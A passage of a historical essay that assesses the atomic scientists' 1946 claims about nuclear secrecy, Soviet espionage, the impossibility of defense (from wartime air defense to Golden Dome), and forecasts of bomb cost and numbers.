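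But good physicists also missed things. Soviet physicists considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator (the material that slows the neutrons) were evenly mixed, and concluded that these would need enriched uranium. According to Ord, they corrected this only in 1943, after spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and then found the right arrangement almost immediately. They also learned of plutonium's value from spies, although an American journal had printed a strong clue in 1940. The American program overlooked the need for fast neutrons in a uranium bomb for two years, until the British pointed it out.

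The best argument for secrecy is the German case. Germany's physicists measured graphite wrongly, rejected it as a moderator and never discovered the mistake. Szilard had persuaded Fermi not to publish the American work on graphite, which might have revealed the error to them. Yet Soviet physicists had published a correct result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice it.

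The most valuable secret before August 1945 was whether a bomb would work at all. Smyth called Hiroshima "the great disclosure". In June 1945, Franck and colleagues had argued that without a demonstration other nations would enter the race reluctantly and "on the basis of guesswork". Soviet behavior supports their argument. According to Holloway, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, asked Stalin in May 1945 for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. The claim "There is no secret" was therefore much more accurate in 1947 than it would have been two years earlier.

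### The Smyth Report

The American government released Smyth's account on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Some officials supported the release because they wanted citizens to know enough to judge atomic policy. The people responsible for secrecy supported it because they expected scientists to talk once they went home, and wanted an official account to mark the limit of what they could say.

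The Smyth Report described the main sites, fission and the chain reaction, and in general terms how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, found that the cuts were larger than what remained. Groves and his advisers removed the metallurgy, much of the chemistry, and the work on the bomb's mechanism, including all mention of implosion, the technique of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives. The report had only two paragraphs on Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources, and its chapter on Los Alamos hardly went beyond April 1943.

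Smyth later named two more omissions: the design of the barriers in the gas-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which separated uranium, and an effect of xenon gas that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. He was only partly right about xenon. Ord, drawing on the historian Richard Rhodes, reports that the first release contained a sentence about this "poisoning" of reactors, which the next release dropped. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, and the deletion alerted them to the problem.

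The Soviet Union printed 30,000 copies of a Russian translation of the Smyth Report in 1946, priced at five rubles, according to Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov. Ord thinks the report mostly confirmed what spies had already told the Soviets.

The censors let the physics through because so much of it was already known. The published story therefore focused on physicists and their equations and largely left out the chemists and engineers. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the book "brilliantly misleading" for this reason. The focus on physics probably also made the scientists' slogan more convincing, since readers who thought the bomb was mainly physics, and could buy the physics in a bookshop, had good reason to believe that nothing remained to hide.

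### What the spies delivered

The Soviet Union did steal secrets and use them. The most important of its several sources was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who joined the British program in 1941 and worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to August 1946. In 1944 Kurchatov noted that the latest batch of documents came to about 3,000 pages, and a later Soviet account gave the total as 10,000.

The table follows Ord's list of the main items. The last column compares them with what the bombings and the Smyth Report made public.

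| Date | Source | What Moscow learned | Public by the end of August 1945? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross, a British official | Summary of the MAUD report, a British study that found a bomb feasible | Yes, in substance |
| March 1943 | Possibly Fuchs | Reactors can run on natural uranium | Yes |
| March 1943 | Possibly Fuchs | Reactors make plutonium, which can be used in a bomb | Yes |
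| February 1945 | Possibly Donald Maclean, a British diplomat | The United States and Britain were cornering the uranium market | No |
| March 1945 | Unknown | Implosion could be useful | No |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos | Parts of the implosion mechanism | No |
| October 1945 | Fuchs | Very detailed description of the implosion bomb | No |

Some of the dates are uncertain. In a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Peierls quotes Holloway as dating Fuchs's detailed description to June 1945. In his notes, Ord credits Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, with a detailed description in October 1944, five months before implosion first appears in Ord's list.

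Implosion was the item most worth stealing. Reactor-made plutonium contains an impurity that sets off the chain reaction too early, so firing one piece into another, which worked for uranium, produces only a fizzle. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test and hadn't known about the problem. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

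Copying still took work. Khariton's team couldn't be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, so they checked all of it. Chernyshev reports that the laboratory set off more than 100 tons of explosives while developing the bomb. Most of the staff didn't know where the design had come from. Kurchatov could not reveal his source, and some colleagues credited him with marvelous intuition.

### How much time the spying saved

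Most estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project are around one to two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by between one and two years, according to a newspaper dispatch, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov told an interviewer "maybe one or two years at most", as quoted in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). Ord gives one to two years as the usual figure for all the spies together. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a range of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. A 1995 profile by the Carnegie Corporation of New York gives Holloway's less exact view as "months or even years".

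The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Dean gave his figure decades before the Soviet archives opened, and later writers may have repeated it because it already sounded reasonable. Smyth thought the effect was impossible to estimate.

Rhodes bases his estimate of two years, which Ord reports, on the fact that spies told Moscow about plutonium in March 1943, whereas the Smyth Report would have revealed it only in August 1945. But for most of those 29 months the Soviet Union had too little uranium to do much with the knowledge. Chernyshev gives its output of uranium ore in concentrates as 2 tons in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor needed nearly 48 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and the first production reactor needed 150 tons. Chernyshev argues that even a decision to speed up the project before August 1945 would hardly have produced a bomb any sooner.

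Soviet teams found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in a warehouse in Germany in 1945, and Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that it had saved a year on the first reactor. If so, the oxide saved about as much time as the whole spy network did by the lower estimates.

The stolen bomb design could also have saved only a limited amount of time. Khariton's laboratory dates from April 1946, and the plutonium for the first bomb wasn't ready until the summer of 1949, so its designers had three years to invent an implosion bomb before a late design would have delayed the test. Los Alamos made implosion its top priority in late 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Khariton's group was smaller and might have needed longer, but probably not two years more than the three it had. The lower half of the usual range of estimates seems more plausible than the upper half.

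In 1943, however, Kurchatov wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, the official supervising him, that the intelligence let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. He knew the project better than any historian can, and a timetable doesn't show the time saved by avoiding dead ends. But he wrote this before he had the uranium to act on most of the intelligence.

### What Soviet physicists did on their own

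In the early 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that the Soviet bomb was mainly their achievement. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this in *The Khariton version*, and the scientists published secret records to support their case. They admitted that intelligence had helped them avoid some wrong approaches but pointed out that it had left many questions unanswered.

The Soviet physicists' prewar work supports the claim that there was no secret to keep, and so do their later designs. By 1948 their laboratory was due to start on four more bombs with different designs. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, describes a bomb tested in 1951 that weighed half as much as the Nagasaki bomb and was twice as powerful. Holloway describes no comparable theft behind the Soviet hydrogen bomb, a type of weapon that uses the fusion of light atoms and can be far more powerful.

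The early hydrogen-bomb work allows a rough comparison between physicists with stolen information and physicists without it. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an account of the design Edward Teller was then pursuing in America. The Soviet leadership set up two groups. Zeldovich's group saw the material, but Igor Tamm's, which included the young Andrei Sakharov, did not. The American design turned out to be a dead end. Sakharov came up with a different one, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 with a force equal to 400,000 tons of TNT. In November 1955 it tested a much more powerful type, which Holloway believes its physicists also worked out themselves. The Americans had first tested that type in November 1952. Judged by that type rather than the 1953 bomb, the Soviet Union was three years behind, compared with four years for the atomic bomb.

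These successes came after the Soviet Union had built its reactors and trained its people on a stolen design, so they are good evidence of Soviet ability in 1950 but somewhat weaker evidence of what the same people could have done alone in 1945.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore set out to test whether physicists without access to secrets could design a bomb. It asked a few newly qualified physicists to act as weapons designers for the "Nth country", the analysts' term for whichever state would get the bomb next.

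David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in the spring of 1964, working half time. Robert Selden joined full time in the spring of 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three received their doctorates in 1964. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes them as having little or no experience in nuclear physics. That somewhat understates Dobson's background, since his research had been on radioactive decay and the magnetism of nuclei. Pipkorn had studied solids, and Selden had studied liquid helium. None had training in the physics of shock waves or in how neutrons spread through a material, and they knew little about reactors.

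The physicists had to design an explosive with a "militarily significant yield" that, built in small numbers, would give a small nation real influence in foreign relations. They could read anything unclassified. They could also ask Livermore's staff for calculations and experiments, but the staff used only open information and never volunteered advice. The physicists needed security clearances because American law made whatever they designed secret from the moment they wrote it down. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint.

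The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb because they considered it more efficient and more interesting, although they thought they could have finished a uranium gun bomb much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results than about an interesting problem. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted the final one in December 1966. The work took about three man-years, but almost half of that went into writing reports, so the design itself took little more than a year and a half of one physicist's time.

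The committee evaluated the design on paper, and nobody built the device. In April 1967 the laboratory gave the physicists the results of an imaginary test. The details are still secret, but the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtained the surviving reports, quotes Dobson as recalling that James Frank of Livermore promised "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an airplane or a truck.

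The experiment is strong evidence that a small team could design a bomb from open sources in the 1960s, but weaker evidence about 1945. The physicists pointed out that they had Livermore's computers and twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They were also in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it.

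The organizers also left out producing the nuclear material, which they called the "first major technical problem", as well as engineering and fabrication. According to a cost appendix, a plant to make 50 kilograms of plutonium would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would have needed several hundred employees and 100 tons of uranium. Frank also doubted that even stolen blueprints would be enough, since much of the skill in building weapons comes from practice and from working beside people who already have it.

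### Materials, industry and ideas

Most of the American budget went to making fissile material, the part that Livermore left out. In Ord's breakdown, Oak Ridge took 60 percent of the money and Hanford 20 percent, while Los Alamos took 4 percent and other research another 4 percent. The Soviet workforce was divided in a similar way. Holloway says the project involved over 600,000 people in 1951, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Khariton's laboratory had employed 1,285 people in 1947, only 36 of them researchers.

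Physicists predicted the bomb's power much more accurately than the cost of the plants needed to make it. The MAUD committee estimated in 1941 that a uranium bomb would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb's force was about 13,000 tons, though it used far more uranium. The committee expected a plant making ten of its bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that. This error supports Groves's complaint that scientists underestimated the industrial work.

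If ideas had been the main obstacle to building a bomb, Britain should have been the second country to test one. Its physicists had worked at Los Alamos, and Fuchs had gone there as a member of their mission, so he could give Britain any information he could give the Soviet Union. Franck and colleagues thought the British knew as much as the Americans about the basic science, though not about the specific engineering processes. Yet Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964, long after the physics had become easier to find.

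Money is a poor measure of how much ideas mattered, however. Ord points out that scientists were cheap but scarce, and he doubts that the Americans could have finished the implosion bomb in time without John von Neumann, Teller and the explosives chemist George Kistiakowsky. A good idea could also reduce the amount of industrial plant needed. The wartime programs gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium, but small teams made them work after the war with fairly minor changes. Ord estimates that they were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. So the industrial obstacle was large in 1945 partly because nobody had yet worked out the easier method.

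### Verdicts on the three claims

**The claim that the physics was known or discoverable was mostly right.** The basic science was public by 1940, and Soviet physicists had calculated the size of a bomb before any spy helped them. But able physicists missed or couldn't have measured a few important things, such as reactor design and the behavior of plutonium. After August 1945, some of this information was available in the Smyth Report.

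**The claim that others could repeat the engineering without help was probably right, but it was never properly tested.** The Soviet Union had stolen documents, German uranium and German specialists, and Britain had taken part in the American project. The later Soviet weapons make it hard to believe that help was essential. But the words "by themselves" in the third of the six statements made the task sound easier than it was, since it took hundreds of thousands of people and a government willing to pay for them.

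The 'forecast that secrecy would gain little time was about half right. If spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, then without it the first Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, about when Seitz and Bethe had expected it. Secrecy could not have preserved the monopoly for a generation, as some officials had hoped it would. But one to two years is a quarter to a half of the four years the monopoly lasted, and a government with a plan for using that time might not have considered it little. The United States lost much of it because, by Ord's estimate, key ideas reached Moscow between two months and two years after the breakthrough. The Soviet Union was unusually well placed to steal them, since its targets were wartime allies and it had many sympathizers in the West, so other secrets of this kind might not get out as fast.

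## The claim that there was no defense

The second of the six statements, that there was no defense, ruled out the hope of shooting down the planes that carried other countries' bombs, which secrecy might delay by only a year or two. "No defense" can mean that nothing would reliably save cities from a determined attacker, or that no defense would do enough good to be worth having. The atomic scientists rarely separated these two claims, which have turned out very differently.

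### Ridenour's argument

Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had worked on radar during the war, made the technical case in "There Is No Defense", his chapter of *One World or None*. According to *Time*'s summary, he argued that a good proportion of the bombs would reach their targets despite the most elaborate precautions, and that a few would be enough.

Air defense in the Second World War worked mainly by wearing the attacker down. If defenders shoot down a tenth of the bombers on every raid before they reach the target, the average bomber gets through nine times before it is destroyed. Nine loads of ordinary explosives do limited damage, and an air force that keeps losing a tenth of its crews soon has to stop. But nine loads of atomic bombs could destroy nine cities, and the attacker might need only one raid. General Arnold estimated that American B-29s could have done all their damage to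 Japan in a single day with $200 million worth of atomic bombs.

The British defense against Germany's V-1 flying bombs had its best day on 28 August 1944, when it shot down 97 of the 101 that approached and only four reached London. This was a success because each V-1 carried less than a ton of explosive, but four atomic bombs would have wrecked much of the city.

Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), scholars of international relations at Yale, also thought a sure defense unlikely in their draft *Atomic Power and World Order*. Sixty years later, the Federation of American Scientists credited Ridenour with predicting cruise missiles and seeing how hard it would be to stop missiles.

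### The arithmetic of leakage

Leakage is the share of attacking weapons that gets through a defense. Suppose an enemy sends $n$ weapons, and the defense has a chance $k$ of stopping each one, independently of the others. The expected number that get through is

$$n(1-k)$$

and the chance that none gets through is

$$k^n$$

A defense with a 90 percent chance of stopping each weapon would let through 10 out of 100 on average, and would have about a 0.003 percent chance of stopping them all. At 99 percent, it would let through one on average and have a 37 percent chance of stopping them all. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 100, it would need about a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one.

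When $k$ is close to 1, the chance of stopping every weapon, $k^n$, is roughly $e^{-n(1-k)}$, so it depends almost entirely on $n(1-k)$, the expected number of weapons that get through. If the attacker doubles the number of weapons, the defender has to halve the failure rate to keep the same odds, which is usually harder than building the extra weapons.

The expected number of weapons that get through doesn't depend on whether the defense's failures are independent, but the chance of stopping every weapon does. A defense that works perfectly nine times in ten and fails completely the tenth time, because the enemy has blinded its main radar, still stops an average of 90 weapons out of 100. But it has a 90 percent chance of stopping them all and a 10 percent chance of stopping none.

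Shared failures are a particular problem for a defender who fires several interceptors at each weapon. If each interceptor hits with probability $p$ and the misses are independent, then $m$ interceptors stop the weapon with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. Four interceptors that each hit 55 percent of the time would stop it about 96 percent of the time. If they always miss together, for example because of a shared design flaw, the probability stays at 55 percent.

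Decoys are cheap objects that look like warheads to the defender's sensors, and they use up the interceptors. Suppose ten warheads arrive with ten decoys each, for a total of 110 objects, and the defender has 44 interceptors and can't tell the objects apart. With one interceptor per object, the defender can engage only 40 percent of them. If the interceptors hit 55 percent of the time, they will stop about two of the ten warheads.

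### Smuggled bombs

Edward Condon, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, warned in *One World or None* that an enemy could attack without planes or rockets. Saboteurs could hide bombs in American cities before a war and set them off on a chosen day. A bomb as powerful as twenty thousand tons of TNT, he wrote, would fit "under the counter of a candy store", and protecting a target would mean clearing the area for at least a mile around it. He thought guarding against such sabotage would require a police state.

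At a closed Senate hearing in 1946, a senator asked Oppenheimer what instrument he would use to find an atomic bomb hidden in a city. Oppenheimer answered, "A screwdriver," meaning that inspectors would have to open every crate. His answer is still partly right. Ports now screen cargo for radiation, but enriched uranium gives off so little penetrating radiation that a modest thickness of lead can hide it.

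Condon's claim that an atomic bomb could be hidden in a candy store was an exaggeration in 1946. The Nagasaki bomb was five feet wide and weighed more than four tons. But in 1953 the United States test-fired an artillery shell with about the power of the Hiroshima bomb, so within seven years a bomb could be made small enough to hide that way.

No smuggled nuclear bomb has exploded in a city in the eighty-one years since Hiroshima, and nobody is known to have smuggled one in. This doesn't refute Condon, who said only that saboteurs might carry out such an attack. But he also called it "an attractive possibility for an aggressor", and governments with nuclear weapons evidently haven't found it very attractive. A hidden bomb is out of its owner's direct control, could provoke a war if someone discovered it, and deters nobody while it is secret. Once governments had missiles, they had little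 reason to accept these risks. Terrorists might accept them, but their main obstacle has been getting the plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Air defense and the first antimissile systems

American air defenses in the early 1950s were much worse than Britain's had been against the V-1. *Candor about the Art of Defense I*, johnw's essay on Oppenheimer's views, quotes an estimate that the American defenses might stop "20 or 30 percent of an enemy attack".

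Oppenheimer wrote in 1953 that he did not believe any defense would be "a permanent solution to the problem of the atom", but in the same essay he recommended a stronger air defense for North America. He thus supported partial protection without expecting perfect protection, a distinction that the movement's slogan did not make.

Ballistic missiles made defense harder. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, burns its engines for three to five minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space for another 20 to 30 minutes before falling through the atmosphere in about a minute. Light decoys, such as balloons, travel alongside the heavy warhead in space because there is no air to slow them. The atmosphere separates them from the warhead only in roughly the last ten seconds, too late to defend more than a small area.

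The antimissile systems of the 1960s used interceptors with nuclear warheads, which could destroy a target without hitting it. But a nuclear explosion at high altitude creates a cloud of electrically charged gas that can blind the defender's own radar. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, cites military research from 1963 on clouds far thinner and smaller than those a nuclear explosion would make. Even these clouds caused some radars to misplace warheads by an average of four kilometers. Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin publicized the problems of decoys and radar blackout in *Scientific American* in 1968.

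In 1969 President Nixon redirected the planned American system, renamed Safeguard, from defending cities to defending missile silos. A partial defense is more useful for silos, because saving half of them preserves many missiles for retaliation, while saving only half of a country's cities would be a failure. But the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to small systems. Safeguard's only site, in North Dakota, began full operation in October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted within days to close it.

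### Reagan, Teller and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, soon nicknamed Star Wars, paid for research on lasers, particle beams and interceptors in space. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, a collection of essays on nuclear weapons in American culture, credits the proposal with undercutting the popular campaign for a nuclear freeze, though the program had not yet produced any defense.

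Edward Teller, who had worked at Los Alamos and then led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb, was the best-known atomic scientist to argue that defense was possible. He thought it morally better to save one's own people than to threaten the enemy's, and titled a 1987 book *Better a Shield Than a Sword*. He believed that even an imperfect defense could prevent a war, because an attacker who couldn't predict which weapons would get through might not dare to start one. Teller also promised new technology, above all a laser that would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams of X-rays and destroy many missiles at once.

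Teller's argument about uncertainty doesn't require a perfect defense, so Ridenour's arithmetic doesn't refute it. But an uncertain attacker can respond by building more missiles, as the leakage formula suggests. Teller's technical forecast is easier to judge. The X-ray laser never became a weapon, and the American Physical Society reports that the 1980s produced no effective system for destroying missiles while their engines were burning.

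One important result of the period came in June 1984, when an Army interceptor, after three failures, destroyed a dummy warhead in space by colliding with it. This showed that interceptors could work without nuclear warheads. Congressional auditors later found that the Army had heated the target and turned it sideways, which made it easier for the interceptor to detect.

### The present American system

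The United States began developing its current defense against ICBMs, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, in the 1990s. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* dates the first program office to April 1997. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and ordered a working system by 2004. To meet the deadline, the Pentagon exempted the program from the usual rule that a weapon must pass tests before the government buys it.

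The system has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. When satellites and radars detect a launch, an interceptor carries a "kill vehicle" about 1.4 meters long into space. The kill vehicle rams the object it identifies as the warhead. The target enters the vehicle's view as a point of light only about a minute before the collision.

The table compares its test record with some results from combat. Except for the V-1 figure, the numbers come from the American Physical Society.

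| Defense | Occasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British guns and fighters | V-1s, 28 August 1944 | Stopped 97 of 101 |
| Patriot | Iraqi missiles, 1991 | Little evidence of more than a few hits |
| Patriot | One missile fired at Riyadh, November 2017 | Five interceptors apparently missed the warhead |
| Iron Dome | Short-range rockets fired at Israel | A claimed 80 to 90 percent of the rockets engaged, 40 to 45 percent of those launched |
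| Israel and its allies | Iranian ballistic missiles, April 2024 | Stopped an estimated 60 to 80 percent of those that didn't fail by themselves |
| Ground-based Midcourse Defense | 20 tests since 1999 | Hit 11 |

Israel's successes, which supporters of missile defense often cite, were against weapons slower and far less destructive than nuclear-armed ICBMs. The rockets that Iron Dome intercepts travel at about one kilometer per second and carry the equivalent of about ten kilograms of TNT, while an ICBM warhead travels at more than seven kilometers per second. In the Iranian attack, about ten missiles hit their targets and did little damage to two air bases and a radar site, but ten nuclear warheads aimed at cities would have been a catastrophe.

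The midcourse system's 55 percent is a rough figure. If all 20 tests had been equally difficult, the results would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent. The tests were also easier than a real attack would be. Only two tests used targets with the range of an ICBM, and in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When testers included decoys, they made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to recognize the difference.

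The testers have never launched more than one attacking missile at a time. They have fired two interceptors at the same target only once, and *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* (Wasserbly) reported a hit. In a real attack, commanders would need four or five interceptors per target, so 44 interceptors could engage only eight to eleven objects, including any decoys. The radar meant to separate warheads from decoys first tracked an ICBM-like target in June 2025, more than three years after it was installed in Alaska (Breaking Defense 2025).

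The American Physical Society studied the defense of the United States against one North Korean ICBM or ten fired in quick succession. It left out missiles with several warheads and warheads that maneuver, which made the defender's job easier. Even so, it concluded that the defense system could not be expected to cope reliably with more than the simplest attacks within 15 years. The Pentagon's testing office was more positive, finding in 2024 that the system, with all its planned sensors, had demonstrated an ability to stop a small number of missiles equipped with simple countermeasures. Neither assessment supports relying on the system against many missiles or good decoys.

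### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger defense, which he later named Golden Dome, meant to protect the country from ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles, including Russia's and China's. In May he promised it within three years for $175 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. 404 Media quotes him as predicting a success rate "very close to 100 percent".

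The plan depends heavily on interceptors in orbit that would destroy missiles before they release warheads and decoys. An interceptor would have to reach a missile within two to four minutes of launch. Because the interceptors circle the earth, most are out of range at any moment, and the defender needs many in orbit to have one in the right place. The American Physical Society calculated that stopping a single North Korean solid-fuel missile would take at least 1,600 interceptors, and that stopping ten launched together would take about 16,000. Giving commanders 30 seconds to decide whether to fire would raise the number needed for ten missiles to 36,000. These totals don't include protection for Alaska or northern cities.

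The society estimated that each additional missile would cost the attacker about $20 million and the defender about 1,000 times as much. Rockets have become much cheaper than it assumed, but launching accounts for only about 40 percent of the cost in its calculation, so the attacker would have an enormous advantage even if launches were free.

But some critics exaggerate the number of interceptors needed. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins 2026) multiplies 1,600 interceptors per missile by 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to get 1.2 million. That ratio applies to missiles launched together from the same area. Missiles launched from widely separated bases would face different parts of the same constellation, so the total would be smaller.

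In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with space-based interceptors accounting for about 60 percent. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that the estimate is based on 7,800 interceptors, which could engage only ten targets at once. The interceptors would therefore cost roughly $70 billion per target. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the system would still probably fail to stop an all-out attack.

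General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts the cost at $185 billion. He told lawmakers that outside estimates just multiply the cost of old systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* notes that his covers ten years, and he may also be planning a smaller system. Much of the design is secret. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that his staff first briefed the budget office only five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026. Senator Angus King concluded at that hearing that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards".

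Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. Congress provided $24.4 billion in 2025 outside the ordinary defense budget, and almost all of the $17.5 billion requested for the following year depended on the same procedure. In Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*, the program's head warns that the program would probably end without the additional money.

Golden Dome's first goals are now much more modest than Trump's promise. Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego report in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) that it will begin by defending American leaders against a nuclear missile strike and the country against a new missile power such as North Korea. They also led the American Physical Society's study, so their article is not an independent second opinion. But the budget office also expects an all-out attack to get through.

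The *Defense Dossier* (2025) from AFPC, a conservative policy institute, argues instead that the United States can build a comprehensive defense and only has to choose to. After seven decades and, by Lamb and Grego's count, more than $500 billion in spending, no system has demonstrated such a defense. If "no defense" means that nobody could reliably protect cities from a major nuclear attack, the claim has been right for eighty years. The Emergency Committee set no deadline, and physics doesn't guarantee that the claim will always hold, but nothing now under construction seems likely to overturn it.

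### What partial protection can do

A defense that would fail against Russia might still stop a missile launched by accident. The table shows the results of the leakage formula for three limited attacks described by Lamb and Grego, assuming independent failures and enough interceptors.

| Attack | Warheads | Chance that none gets through if the defense stops 90 percent | If it stops 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
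| One missile launched by accident | 5 to 10 | 59 to 35 percent | 95 to 90 percent |
| Limited Russian or Chinese strike | 60 | 0.2 percent | 55 percent |
| Unauthorized launch by one Russian submarine | About 100 | 0.003 percent | 37 percent |

Even one submarine could launch enough warheads for Ridenour's argument to hold. But against a single missile with one warhead and no good decoys, the present system might well save a city. If four interceptors performed as well as in the tests, they would stop the warhead between 55 and 96 percent of the time, depending on how closely their failures are linked. Whether that protection justifies the cost and other countries' reactions is a fair question, and the American Physical Society thinks the drawbacks of the current program outweigh its benefits. But "no defense" implies that there is no protection to weigh against those drawbacks.

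Missile defense also has uses that Ridenour's argument doesn't cover. The defense analyst Tom Karako told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that an enemy could now attack the United States from long range with conventional weapons, perhaps without provoking nuclear retaliation. Stopping 80 percent of those weapons would be valuable, as stopping most of the V-1s was in 1944.

Civil defense can save lives without stopping any weapons. Fallout, the radioactive dust from an explosion near the ground, weakens quickly. Its radiation falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth as strong as after one hour. People who spend two weeks behind thick walls can therefore avoid most of the dose. Shelters do much less against blast, especially from hydrogen bombs. A bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima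 produces the same blast pressure over about a hundred times the area.

In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment collected estimates of American deaths in an all-out Soviet attack. One Defense Department study put them at 155 to 165 million without civil defense, 110 to 145 million if people used shelters near their homes, and 40 to 55 million if they left the cities beforehand. The estimates leave out later deaths from hunger and disease, and the last one depends on several days' warning and an orderly evacuation. Boyer is scathing about the experts of the 1950s and 1960s who insisted that with proper planning a nuclear war would not be so bad. They made survival sound too easy, but achieving even a modest part of the estimated reduction would save tens of millions of lives.

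If "no defense" meant that nothing could give useful protection, it was wrong, and some of the atomic scientists knew that partial measures could help. The Franck Report had recommended scattering the cities if no agreement could be reached. Einstein considered the same idea in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947) and was glad that the United States hadn't done it. He objected that it would convince other nations that Americans were resigned to atomic war and preparing for it, and so make the war more likely. He didn't argue that it would fail to protect anyone.

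## Forecasts of the arms race, its spread and its cost to society

The atomic scientists believed that the bomb could not be kept secret for long or reliably defended against, so they expected governments to keep building bombs until an agreement or a war stopped them. They made forecasts about the weapons, the number of countries that would own them, and the arms race's effect on free societies.

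### Cheap, numerous and more destructive

When the Emergency Committee announced the six statements in November 1946, Urey gave a figure for the first. Atomic bombs cost "from one to two million dollars each", he said, according to *Atom Bombs Cheaper* (1946), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Grey River Argus. He thought no other explosive was as cheap for the destruction it caused.

The bomb project had cost about $2 billion, according to The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), and had produced three explosions by the end of the war, at nearly $700 million each. Urey must have meant the cost of one more bomb once the plants were running. If so, his estimate was a little high. A Brookings Institution study led by Stephen Schwartz estimated in 1998 that the United States had spent about $409 billion, in 1996 dollars, on developing and making some 70,000 warheads. That averages about $5.8 million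 each, or roughly $700,000 in 1946 dollars, even with the plants included.

But warheads made up only about 7 percent of the nuclear spending in that study. Most of the money paid for the missiles, bombers and submarines that carried them, so Urey's price was a poor guide to the cost of an arms race. According to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a review of six decades of nuclear forecasts, the physicist Christopher Hohenemser pointed out in 1962 that long-range delivery systems would be prohibitively expensive for new nuclear powers.

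The first statement also claimed that bombs could "now" be made in large numbers. According to figures the American government later declassified, it had nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. The claim became true only a few years later.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues: a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years | June 1945 | Tested five weeks later |
| The same: a "really substantial stockpile" in five or six years | June 1945 | About 300 American bombs in 1950 and 440 in 1951 |
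| The same: bombs will stay scarce while they depend on uranium and thorium | June 1945 | About 70,300 warheads worldwide in 1986, still dependent on uranium |
| Urey: bombs will become more destructive | November 1946 | 15 million tons of TNT in 1954, 50 million in 1961 |

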